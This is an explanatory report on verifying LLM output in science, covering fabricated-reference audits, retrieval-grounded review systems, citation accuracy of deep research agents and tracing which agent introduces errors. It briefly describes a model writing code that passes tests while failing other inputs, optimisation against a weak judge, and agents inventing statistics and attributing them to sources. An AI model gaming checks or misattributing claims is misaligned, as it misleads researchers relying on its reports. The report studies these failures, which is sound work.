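# Guardrails for language models in scientific work that has no downstream verifier

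## What a downstream verifier is, and why much scientific work lacks one

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, from patterns in very large collections of writing. Researchers use them to read literature, extract numbers from tables and spectra, analyse data and draft conclusions. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, observe that the models give right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, so a researcher has to work out a result again before relying on it. In programming and formal mathematics, automated checks can do much of this work. Tests can expose errors in a program, and a proof checker rejects a proof with a gap. A downstream verifier is a check of this kind, outside the model, that accepts or rejects the output reliably and with little effort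 before anyone relies on it. Literature summaries, tables of extracted data and interpretations of results usually reach their readers without one. Guardrails are components that people put around a model to fill part of that gap. They check, block, repair or flag the model's inputs or outputs while it is in use.

Suppose a research group wants to pool the results of 200 clinical trials of a blood-pressure drug. It gives the trial reports to a model, which fills a table with ten values per trial, such as sample sizes, doses, mean changes and standard deviations, for a total of 2,000 cells. For trial 137, the model enters a standard error in the column for standard deviations. This mistake could easily go unnoticed. The spreadsheet accepts the number, and the statistics script runs but gives trial 137 far too much weight, which shifts the pooled average a little. A co-author reading down the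 column sees a smallish number among others, and a journal referee sees mainly the average. The people who ran trial 137 might spot the mistake if they read the table. Otherwise, someone has to check the value against the trial report. At three minutes a cell, checking the whole table takes 100 hours, roughly the labour the group hoped to save.

People often discover such errors by luck. Nature (2026) describes how Cabanac, a researcher at the University of Toulouse, found a reference to his own work that he did not recognise. The title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the journal was wrong and the identifier did not lead to the preprint. Another reader would probably have missed it. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had deliberately checked every reference in a commentary he had polished with a chatbot,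 but still missed one that the chatbot had invented. A journal editor queried it. Anyone can look up a reference, but a wrong standard deviation is harder to catch because it looks like any other number.

### Three properties of a verifier

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) sets three requirements for a verifier. It must be sound, meaning that its acceptances track the truth. Running it must take far fewer resources than producing a candidate answer. It must also be robust under optimisation, meaning that a generator trained against it cannot systematically get false claims accepted.

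Unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, come close to being a complete downstream verifier. They take seconds, and a broken sorting routine fails them no matter who wrote it or how good its comments are. But they miss errors on inputs they don't include, and a language model with access to the tests can write code that passes them and fails on every other input.

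Lean, a language for writing mathematics, comes closer. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. Medvedev and colleagues write that in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. They call the release the largest demonstration so far that such a check can apply to claims no human has gone through by hand. Lean does not check whether a proof's assumptions are reasonable or whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a person still has to judge both.

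Robustness matters even to a researcher who never trains a model, because anyone who generates twenty summaries and keeps the one that an automatic judge scores highest is already optimising against that judge. Reddy M and Karmakar show the effect in a small test environment. Each task has a hidden program of four steps built from six arithmetic operations, and a candidate program's real score is the share of eight input-output pairs it reproduces when run. They compared selection by this score with selection by a learned judge, a regression on surface features of the program text, fitted to 1,000 labelled programs per task. For each method, they drew N candidates and kept the one that scored highest. With one candidate, the real score was 0.079 under either method. Selecting by real score raised it to 0.831 at N = 2,048. When they used the learned judge instead, the judge's scores kept rising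 with N, but the real score peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104.

That judge was deliberately shallow, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how a current model would perform as a judge. In a richer set of programs, the real score levelled off instead of falling. When language models judged real code, a stronger judge held up significantly better than a weak one.

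For an idealised case there is a formula. Let G be the true quality of a candidate and P the judge's score, both standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ. Choosing the candidate with the highest score out of N then gives an expected true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{i^*}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i P_i\big] \approx \rho\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

A judge with ρ = 0.5 therefore delivers half the improvement that a sound verifier would. To match a sound verifier choosing among N candidates, the judge needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates, which here is N⁴. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that this formula greatly overstates the extra candidates needed when N is small, and that ρ predicts poorly when the normal model fails. The only prediction that held in all their tests was that selecting with a more faithful judge improves real quality more. In their view, verifiers with all three properties exist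 today only where there is a proof kernel, a program to execute or the rules of a game.

### The missing checks, use by use

Most scientific work falls outside those areas, for different reasons. Sometimes no procedure could settle the question, even in principle. Sometimes a procedure exists but takes months, and quite often one exists but nobody runs it.

Extracted data, as in the case of the 200 trials, can be checked by comparing each value with the trial report. This takes little judgement, and careful review teams have two people extract the same values independently and then settle the differences. The check goes unused because it takes about as much work as extracting the data by hand, and a team that used a model to avoid that work is unlikely to want to do it afterwards. A few values are hard to check even against the report, for instance when a paper gives a value only as a point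 in a figure or gives two values that disagree.

A reader can check each statement in a literature summary by reading the source it cites, but readers rarely do. A summary also contains claims about the literature as a whole, such as that no trial has tested a higher dose. To check a claim like this, someone has to repeat the search, and finding nothing makes the claim more likely but doesn't prove it. Competent readers will also disagree about whether the summary gave dissenting studies due weight, and no procedure can settle the disagreement.

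Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the use of AI across the whole course of research, that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. In scientific code, tests can catch such errors in the parts with known answers, such as a unit conversion or an integral with a closed form, and these tests are easy to write. A simulation as a whole may have no expected output to compare with, because the group is running it to find an answer nobody knows.

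An analyst also makes choices on the way to a result, such as whether to drop three outliers, adjust for age or take logarithms. Rerunning the script shows that the numbers follow from these choices but not that the choices were sensible, and many of them have no single right answer for a verifier to check against. Medvedev and colleagues add that, in practice, many of a field's rules are unwritten, including significance thresholds, admissible transformations and sampling assumptions, so a checker cannot apply them unless someone has encoded them.

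Interpretations cannot be checked in the strict sense. "The spectrum indicates a second phase" generalises from observations, and no quantity of data turns it into a deduction. Medvedev and colleagues make this point about theories in general, saying that such claims become provable only once somebody adds assumptions, such as a probability model, and that the proof is then only as good as the assumptions. Reddy M and Karmakar offer "this drug target is promising" as an example of an empirical claim that nobody can yet reliably translate into formal terms. Researchers can still derive a prediction from an interpretation and test it.

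Laboratory experiment is also the check on a ranking of hypotheses. When a model ranks fifty candidate drug targets, experiments test the ranking months later and at some expense. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that proof establishes mathematical claims and physical experiment establishes empirical ones. He adds that nature, though noisy and hard to read, does not try to deceive the scientist. Experiment therefore scores well on robustness and, within its noise, on soundness, but it is expensive. Robots have cut the cost in narrow domains. Adam, a machine that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, selected and ran its own experiments and used the results to revise the probabilities of its hypotheses.

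Most groups, though, can test only the top few entries of a list. The rest go untested, so if the model ranked a good idea forty-eighth, nobody discovers the mistake. Mistakes at the top are eventually discovered. Kong and colleagues note that generated ideas can look promising and then weaken once someone implements them.

### Supported and true

Several of these checks compare a claim with the passage cited for it, which together form a claim-source pair. The comparison tests whether the passage supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. If trial 137 reports a drop of 8 mmHg and the summary gives 8 mmHg, the claim is supported, even if the trial staff mixed up their samples and the drug does nothing. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a summary states a correct fact and cites a paper that never mentions it.

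A source can be real and still not support the claim it is cited for. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a government-funded study of China's space industry, since retracted, had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. One of its sources was a Chinese government policy document on eye health, which exists, but it is hard to see what claim it could support in a paper about space.

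*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that small groups can host themselves, credits the CiteTracer framework of Li and colleagues with separating whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. Whether the claim is true is a third question, and comparing texts cannot answer it. A system that ties every sentence to a real and relevant passage will still repeat any errors in the literature. This may be acceptable in a literature summary, since the reader asked what the literature reports, but not in a pooled estimate of a drug's effect.

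### How to count a checker's mistakes

A checker is any automatic component that gives a verdict on an output and can be wrong. Its detection rate, which statisticians call recall or sensitivity, is the share of bad items that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags. How much a user should trust a flag depends on these two rates and on the prevalence, which is the share of items that are bad before any check.

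Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 cells in the table of trials are wrong, a prevalence of 5%, and that a checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cells | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right cells | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| All cells | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |

Of the 270 flagged cells, 80 are wrong, so the flags have a precision of 30%. The residual error is 1.2%, because 20 of the 1,730 cells that pass are also wrong. Rechecking only the flagged cells takes 13.5 hours instead of 100 and leaves those 20 errors in the table. Whether the time saved justifies the remaining errors depends on what the table is for.

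If the model improves so that only 10 cells are wrong, the same checker flags 8 of them along with 199 correct cells, and its precision drops to 4%. Someone who finds one real error in every 26 flags may well stop looking at them closely. Such low precision is normal when errors are rare. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, started with 464 candidates, and a conservative manual check confirmed 30 as hallucinated, about one in fifteen.

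At a larger scale the false positive rate has to be tiny. In May 2026 Topaz and his colleagues published an audit of biomedical references in *The Lancet*. According to the passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they checked 97.1 million references, classified 4,046 as fabricated, and had three reviewers judge 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, which gave a precision of 91%. That implies about 360 false flags, or about four per million references. At a rate of one in a thousand, about 97,000 false flags would have outnumbered the roughly 3,700 real cases. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the project's hardest technical problem. The validation did not estimate the detection rate, so how many fabricated references the system missed is unknown.

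### Cheap to generate, expensive to check

Science has never had a verifier for most of its output, but it has managed without one. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, attributes this to the effort a plausible paper used to require. Writing one took expertise, data and a good deal of time, and few people would go to that trouble carelessly, so the effort worked as a rough filter before peer review. Language models have removed much of that effort, but checking whether a paper's claims hold has not become comparably easier. Ma argues that peer review, citation and journal prestige all relied on the old ratio between the effort of producing a paper and the effort of checking it, and that they lose their ability to separate sound papers from unsound ones when that ratio shifts. A research community can check its papers only if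 the time needed to check one, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the hours its members can spare.

The production side has become very cheap indeed. Kong and colleagues cite one system that generated complete papers at roughly $15 each, and another that ran for 228 hours and turned out 100 papers, one every 2.3 hours. Whether those papers were any good is a separate matter, and a costly one to settle. Ma lists what it involves: find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions that the author left unstated, test whether the evidence really bears the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. A reviewer can often form a first view of novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. Validity requires following the whole chain of reasoning, which prose tends to hide, and every new reader who wants to verify the paper has to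 reconstruct the chain again. (Ma's own remedy is for authors to publish a structured graph of claims and evidence next to the paper.)

Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better models, by inventing less and catching more errors as checkers, will solve this without any redesign. First, paper mills, which sell manuscripts to order, and authors in a hurry can keep using weaker models for as long as plausible papers bring rewards. Second, better models help generation more than checking. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers with little extra effort, but a better checker still has to work through each paper, and checking a complex argument is harder to split into parallel pieces than writing a plausible one.

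The point about weaker systems seems hard to rebut for the public literature. It has less force inside a single research group, which chooses its own tools and does not want to fool itself. The point about scaling is less convincing. A thousand copies of a checker can read a thousand papers at once, and some of the evidence Ma cites for the weakness of models as critics dates from 2024, several generations of models ago. Ma's paper is a position paper and does not measure how well the old filter worked.

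The objection still leaves the problem of knowing whether a checker has improved. That requires items with known answers, and producing them is the laborious human work that everyone hoped to avoid. Better generators make this worse, because errors become rarer and people must label more items to find enough of them. Ma also accepts the criticism that, in empirical fields, only reproducing the work really settles whether it is valid. He claims only that checking the argument takes a lot of work in itself and that too little has been done to reduce it.

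### A measured case: references to works that do not exist

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a preprint of May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how much of one kind of error gets through. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, from which the researchers took a random tenth of recent papers.

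The citation check tested only whether a work with the cited title exists. A search of an index built from the Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex catalogues found 95.1% of the titles. A language model then helped set aside entries that were not academic works and clean up badly parsed titles, and a second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The remaining titles were then looked up in Google Scholar.

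An unmatched title may still belong to a real work. References failed to match long before language models, because of formatting errors or because the catalogues do not cover every obscure source. The share of these failures stayed fairly steady through late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as their method's error rate and count only the excess as hallucinated. The method can therefore estimate hallucinations across the whole population of references, but it cannot identify any particular reference as fake.

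By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references across the four collections, assuming the trend continued from August to December.

The weak point of this design is the baseline. If authors had begun citing more works that catalogues miss for some other reason, the excess would have grown without any invented references. But the estimated rate of invented references rises with the estimated use of language models in the writing, both across arXiv subfields (a correlation of 0.44) and from paper to paper, which is evidence against that as the main explanation. In other respects the count is probably too low, because the method accepts any reference with a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference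 that a title search would have accepted, since its title and venue belong to a real publication, although every listed author is wrong and the page number is impossible.

Zhao and colleagues found many papers with a few invented references, but hardly any growth in papers whose references were mostly invented. This suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking each one up. On arXiv, authors who cited invented works had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. They presumably know the literature less well and are less likely to notice that a title does not exist.

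Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv moderation and journal review let most invented references through. arXiv's moderators screen submissions with the help of automatic tools but do not systematically audit references. In 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, invented references appeared at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, so moderation does remove some of them along with other poor work. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed. For journals, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and compared them with their published versions in PubMed Central. After peer review and editing, 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints remained.

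Other audits also find that fabricated references are increasing, but their estimates of the number differ widely. The *Lancet* team found 4,046 in PubMed Central papers from more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for the same archive in August 2025 alone. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team could check. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) or a PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have neither. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* reports that *Nature* screened 4,000 articles with a commercial tool, had people examine the 100 most suspicious, and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. Extrapolated from the 4,000 articles to about seven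 million publications from 2025, that makes more than 110,000 affected works.

The newest figures again come from Topaz's group, whose audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that one paper in 1,600 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts confirmed 85.8% of a random sample of 400 flags. At the time of the audit, journals had retracted two of the 619 affected papers. The study by Zhao and colleagues was still listed as a preprint when preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) discussed it in mid-November.

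All these audits count nonexistent references, which are the easiest errors to find because free catalogues of published works were already available to check them against. There is no such catalogue for checking the standard deviation of trial 137. Zhao and colleagues also stress that nonexistent references are the easiest errors to find. They think real references that do not support the claim are more common and harder to detect, though they did not measure them.

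Journals let through 85% of the errors that are easiest to catch, but they don't necessarily let through more of the difficult ones. Referees rarely look up references, but they do read methods and results, so they may be better at catching a strange interpretation than a cited title that can't be found. They are probably less likely to catch a wrong cell in a table of 2,000, because most referees never open the table. The audits of references cannot measure how often language models introduce these harder errors into published work, or how many survive review.

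## Tying answers to retrieved literature

A language model that writes from memory predicts references the way it predicts any other text, which is probably how many of the invented references in those audits arose. With retrieval grounding, which engineers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches documents relevant to the question, and the model then has to answer from them and cite them. Because each reference comes from a fetched document, the cited work nearly always exists, and the reader has a passage to compare with each claim. The passage may still not support the claim, and recent tests of this have had much worse results.

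### One question through the pipeline

OpenScholar, a system that writes short literature reviews, is a convenient example because its developers released the model, the index and the data. Akari Asai, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in February 2026. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it with the University of Washington. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes a corpus of 45 million open-access papers with an index of passages from their full text.

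Suppose the group with the 200 blood-pressure trials asks OpenScholar whether the drug works less well in patients with chronic kidney disease. Long before anyone asked, software had cut every paper into short passages, and a small neural network called the retriever had turned each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the retriever so that passages about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The stored vectors make up the index.

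The retriever now turns the group's question into a vector q in the same way, and the software ranks each passage vector p by how closely it lines up with q, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert p \rVert}$$

This is fast even for millions of passages, because the index already holds their vectors, but it is also crude. The sentence "We excluded patients with chronic kidney disease" shares most of its words with the question and may rank near the top, although it contains no answer.

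A second model, the reranker, therefore reads the question together with each of the best candidates and scores how well the passage answers it. This filters out more of the passages that don't answer the question, but the reranker must run separately on each passage for every question, so running it on the whole index would take too much computation. The highest-scoring passages are numbered and given to the language model. The model drafts an answer and puts a passage number after each statement, though it can still pick the wrong one. Software then turns the numbers into references.

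Next, the model criticises its own draft. For example, it might flag that the answer covers moderate kidney disease but omits patients on dialysis. It then uses that feedback as a new query, retrieves passages on dialysis, and revises the text. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release for the *Nature* paper, calls this a self-assessment mechanism. It can fill gaps, but it is not a downstream verifier, because a model that misread a passage while drafting may well misread it again while criticising the draft.

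OpenScholar runs its steps in a fixed order, whereas PaperQA2 lets the model choose the order. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) presented PaperQA2, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes the design of its predecessor, PaperQA. The model has three tools, for searching, gathering evidence and answering, and it can repeat the first two until it has enough evidence. So if a search for "chronic kidney disease" finds little, the model can try "renal impairment" before answering. This flexibility requires more model calls per question and makes the procedure less predictable.

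The two teams also tested different things. PaperQA's developers wrote LitQA, a set of multiple-choice questions (50 in the first version) about findings in papers. Each question has a known answer, so scoring is easy, but a good score does not show that a review several paragraphs long would be right. Asai and colleagues wrote a test of long answers, which are much harder to score.

Other systems use OpenScholar as a component. *Medea*, a paper on an AI agent for finding drug targets, describes a model that extracts search terms, queries the Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex catalogues in parallel, and removes duplicates by comparing exact titles and DOIs. The model then scores each paper for relevance and type of study, and passes the remaining papers to OpenScholar for synthesis. Comparing exact titles and DOIs can miss a preprint whose title changed on publication, since the journal version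 has its own DOI, and the synthesis would then treat one trial as two pieces of evidence.

### How well OpenScholar did

ScholarQABench, the test for long answers, covers computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Nature Asia reports that OpenScholar beat PaperQA2 by 5.5% on correctness and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by 6.1%. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. GPT-4o invented 78 to 90% of its citations. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that the researchers found no invented citations from OpenScholar in computer science or biomedicine. An OpenScholar review costs 1 to 5 cents.

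GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and several generations of models have replaced it. It also had to cite from memory, so its invented references mainly show what happens without retrieval. PaperQA2 is a more informative comparison because it also retrieves papers, and OpenScholar's lead over it is modest.

Experts also compared OpenScholar's answers with ones written by PhD students and postdocs. They preferred one version's answers 51% of the time and another's 70%. But those answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words respectively, against 424 for the human ones, and Times Higher Education reports that the *Nature* paper attributes the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. A reader who prefers the longer answer has not necessarily checked it. Asai and colleagues say that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

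### Newer models with web search

Many people now use newer models as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in this role, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions needed several sources and were general rather than specifically scientific. A rule-based program extracted each sentence with its citation, fetched the cited page and tested whether the link opened. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

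For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. For the 11 commercial models, 81 to 96% of the cited pages were on topic. The cited pages supported the facts much less often, from 24% of citations for the open-source OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two newer versions scored lower on this measure than the ones before them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% against 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48% against 59% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet improved from 52% in version 4.5 to 59% in version 4.6.

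Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls an agent could make, which limits how deeply it can search. The table gives the share of citations whose facts the grader confirmed.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
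| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that an agent given many sources divides its attention among too many of them and confuses which fact came from which source.

Part of the fall may have a less worrying explanation. After two searches, an agent has found little and can make only a few claims, mostly easy ones. After 150, it can write about subgroups, doses and exceptions, where there is more to get wrong. The share of unsupported claims would then rise even if the agent were as reliable as before on any given claim. The experiment did not follow the same claims across search depths, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart, and it did not measure what the shallow reports left out.

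Onweller and colleagues calibrated the grader by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they report no error rate for it. A fact scored zero if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judgement was uncertain, so GPT-5.4's 48% does not mean that 52% of its facts were false. For the relevance check, the grader received at most 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words, which in a scientific paper covers the abstract and the start of the introduction. They state no such limit for the factual check, but in their published procedure both checks receive the same fetched text. If the limit did apply, the grader would have rejected correct numbers taken from a results table further down the page.

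The rule for pairing sentences with citations may also lower the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often intend this, but a linking remark or general statement then counts as a failed citation if the source doesn't contain it.

The samples also look small. Onweller and colleagues report 130 queries, but the success rates of all 14 models are multiples of one thirtieth (such as 16.7%, 83.3% and 96.7%). A set of 130 queries would not produce that pattern, so each model may have answered only 30. Onweller and colleagues do not say how many queries they ran at each search depth, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls would fit a sample of only 14 citations. GPT-5.4 scored 17 to 37% with 70 to 150 calls in the depth experiment but 48% in the main comparison, where the commercial models made 73 to 211 calls.

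DeepResearch Bench, an earlier test that Du and colleagues published in 2025, supplied some of the 130 queries and also used a model as grader. Leading systems of that time had much higher citation accuracy on it, roughly 78 to 94%. The systems, the graders and the rules for pairing claims with sources all differed, so the gap does not show that citations have got worse. Automatic checkers also disagree considerably about what counts as support. The fall with search depth is more credible than the absolute scores, because the same grader and rules applied at every depth and the fall appears in both models. Its size is uncertain, above all for GPT-5.4.

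### Which part of the system makes the mistake

A deep research system usually divides its work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A searcher condenses web search results, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this process to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little with each retelling. They developed a method for finding which agent introduced the error in a sentence.

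Their method checks one sentence of an agent's output against only the input that agent received. Suppose the orchestrator's final report states that the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg in dialysis patients. A model acting as judge first looks for the exact words in the orchestrator's input that support this. If they don't fully support it, the orchestrator has hallucinated. If they do, the judge removes every supporting note that has no citation and tests the sentence again. If the sentence is no longer fully supported, the orchestrator relied on uncited material. Finally, the judge checks whether the sentence's own citations are missing or cover only part of the evidence. If the orchestrator passes every test, the method repeats them on the agent that wrote the supporting note, and continues back in this way until it finds a fault or reaches an original document.

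Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three leading open-source systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. They checked up to ten sentences or snippets for each system on each question, and the table shows the share with a mistake.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
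| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes chapters) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Copying a snippet from one document, or summarising one document, went well. Most problems start with combining documents, which makes up nearly all of a literature review. The problems with AI-Q's searcher summaries fit this pattern, because each summary condensed all the documents that a search had returned.

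In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because the tracing method works backward from the end and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invented a number and the orchestrator then dropped a citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. Most of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and about 30% were hallucinations.

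TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, failed differently. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports, and its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them. Only 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent. Yet TrajectoryKit was competitive with MS-Agent on the benchmark's measure of report quality, so a high score on that measure is weak evidence that a report's citations support its claims.

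The judge, GPT-5 mini, also makes mistakes. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdicts matched human annotators' 76% of the time. The annotators were graduate students paid $35 an hour, and each sentence took them about ten minutes, which cost almost $6. OpenScholar writes a review for less than a hundredth of that. Hirsch and colleagues also left out tables, so their figures don't cover cells like those in the group's table of 200 trials.

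They then tested two repairs to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of properly cited sentences from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors were near four percentage points, so that gain could be partly chance. The snippets also raised the share of citations that pass a precision test from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is less likely to be chance. Neither repair lowered the quality score, and both are easy to copy.

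A passage copied word for word can still mislead without its context. A trial report might give a fall of 8 mmHg and say two sentences later that this applies only to patients who completed the study. If the passage ends between the two statements, the model never receives the condition. The same problem occurs when a table's numbers are separated from the column headings, which give the units and show whether a figure is a standard error or a standard deviation. A model can also misread a complete passage, for instance by reporting a fall of 8 mmHg relative to placebo as a fall from the patients' starting values. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists two further errors: crediting a finding to the wrong source, and summarising what the model learned in training instead of the documents it was given.

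### Errors that come in with the sources

Hirsch and colleagues' method does not look beyond the original documents or check their accuracy, so it cannot detect when the search missed an important paper or when a retrieved paper is wrong.

A system can miss relevant papers for several reasons. OpenScholar's index contains only open-access work, so it lacks the full text of paywalled trials. The search step in *Medea* returns abstracts, which may well not mention how the drug did in kidney patients. Suppose an index holds 70% of the trials that studied such patients, the first search finds 80% of those, and the reranker keeps 90% of the trials found. The answer rests on about half the relevant trials (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50), even though every sentence in it may have a supporting passage. The group loses only precision if the missing trials resemble the others, but the answer may be biased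 if large company-funded trials tend to be behind paywalls. A log of the queries and of the papers the system saw only as abstracts would at least let the group judge how much is missing.

Retracting a paper changes neither its text nor its vector, so its passages rank as high as before unless someone removes them from the index or adds a filter. The retraction notice usually appears as a separate document, and copies of the paper in other archives may lack it. Checking each cited paper's DOI against a retraction database when the answer is written, and not just when the index is built, catches papers retracted in between. But this check finds only formal retractions, which journals are slow to issue, as Topaz's group found in October.

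Outdated sources are harder to filter, because no database marks them. A treatment guideline from 2015 and its replacement from 2025 use nearly the same words, so they match a question about equally well. A ranking that uses citation counts may place the older one higher, because it has had ten more years to collect citations. Sorting by date helps with guidelines but is a poor rule for trials, where a large old study can be worth more than a small recent one.

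A fluent summary may hide a conflict between its sources. If one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg in kidney patients and another finds no effect, a model might write that the drug has "a modest effect" and cite both, though neither trial found that. Carefully comparing the claim with its sources should catch this error, but it would miss a summary that cites only the first trial, because that trial fully supports the summary. Catching the omission requires a search for opposing evidence, and FutureHouse built ContraCrow, a companion to PaperQA2, to look for such contradictions. A search can find both trials, but the reader still has to weigh them by their doses, patients and methods.

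Literature that models have invented can also enter an index. An invented reference does little harm by itself, because the retriever has no text to fetch, but the sentence that cites it enters the index as part of a real paper. A system can then retrieve that sentence and cite the real paper for it. A reader who follows the citation will find that the paper says exactly what the summary claims, and only someone who also checks the paper's reference will discover that the source doesn't exist. Generated papers are a more direct problem. People can produce them easily and in bulk, and an index that adds preprints automatically will add these too.

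### A result that nobody has published

Retrieval helps least with new results. When a group calculates a pooled average for a drug from its own table and script, no earlier paper can contain that result. The retriever still returns the nearest passages, because it ranks whatever is in the index. If one of them reports a similar figure for a related drug, the model may cite it, which makes the new estimate look established. The model may also replace the group's value with one from the literature. Requiring a citation for every sentence makes both errors more likely, so the instructions should let the model mark a statement as the group's own result.

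Claims of novelty have a similar weakness. If the group writes that it is the first to pool these trials, a search that finds no earlier attempt supports the claim only to the extent that the index covers the relevant literature.

Retrieval can still supply earlier estimates for comparison. The group would recheck its table at once if the pooled effect were larger than that of any single trial. The standard error entered for trial 137 changes the average only slightly, so a comparison with the literature would probably not reveal it.

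## Checking references against bibliographic databases

Many people use models without retrieval, and even a model that has just fetched a paper may change an author or a year when writing the reference. Software can check for such errors afterwards by searching bibliographic databases for each reference. Few other checks on scientific text come this close to a downstream verifier, but most of the references that even a good checker flags are genuine.

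### The lookup, step by step

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe one such program, their bibtex-updater, in *HALLMARK*. It reads reference lists in BibTeX, a format that labels the author, title, year and other parts of each reference. (With plain text, software has to find these parts first, and a title cut off in the wrong place may match nothing later.) The program checks each reference in five steps.

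1. It looks for faults that need no search, such as a year in the future, and sends the DOI to doi.org, the site that redirects each DOI to its publication. Only a rejection by doi.org itself counts against the reference, because a publisher's site may block automatic visitors.
2. It searches Crossref (where publishers register DOIs), DBLP (a catalogue of computer science) and Semantic Scholar for the title and first author. If the reference has an arXiv number, it looks that up too.
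3. It scores how closely each record resembles the reference and keeps the best one.
4. It compares that record with the reference field by field: DOI, title, authors, year and venue, meaning the journal or conference.
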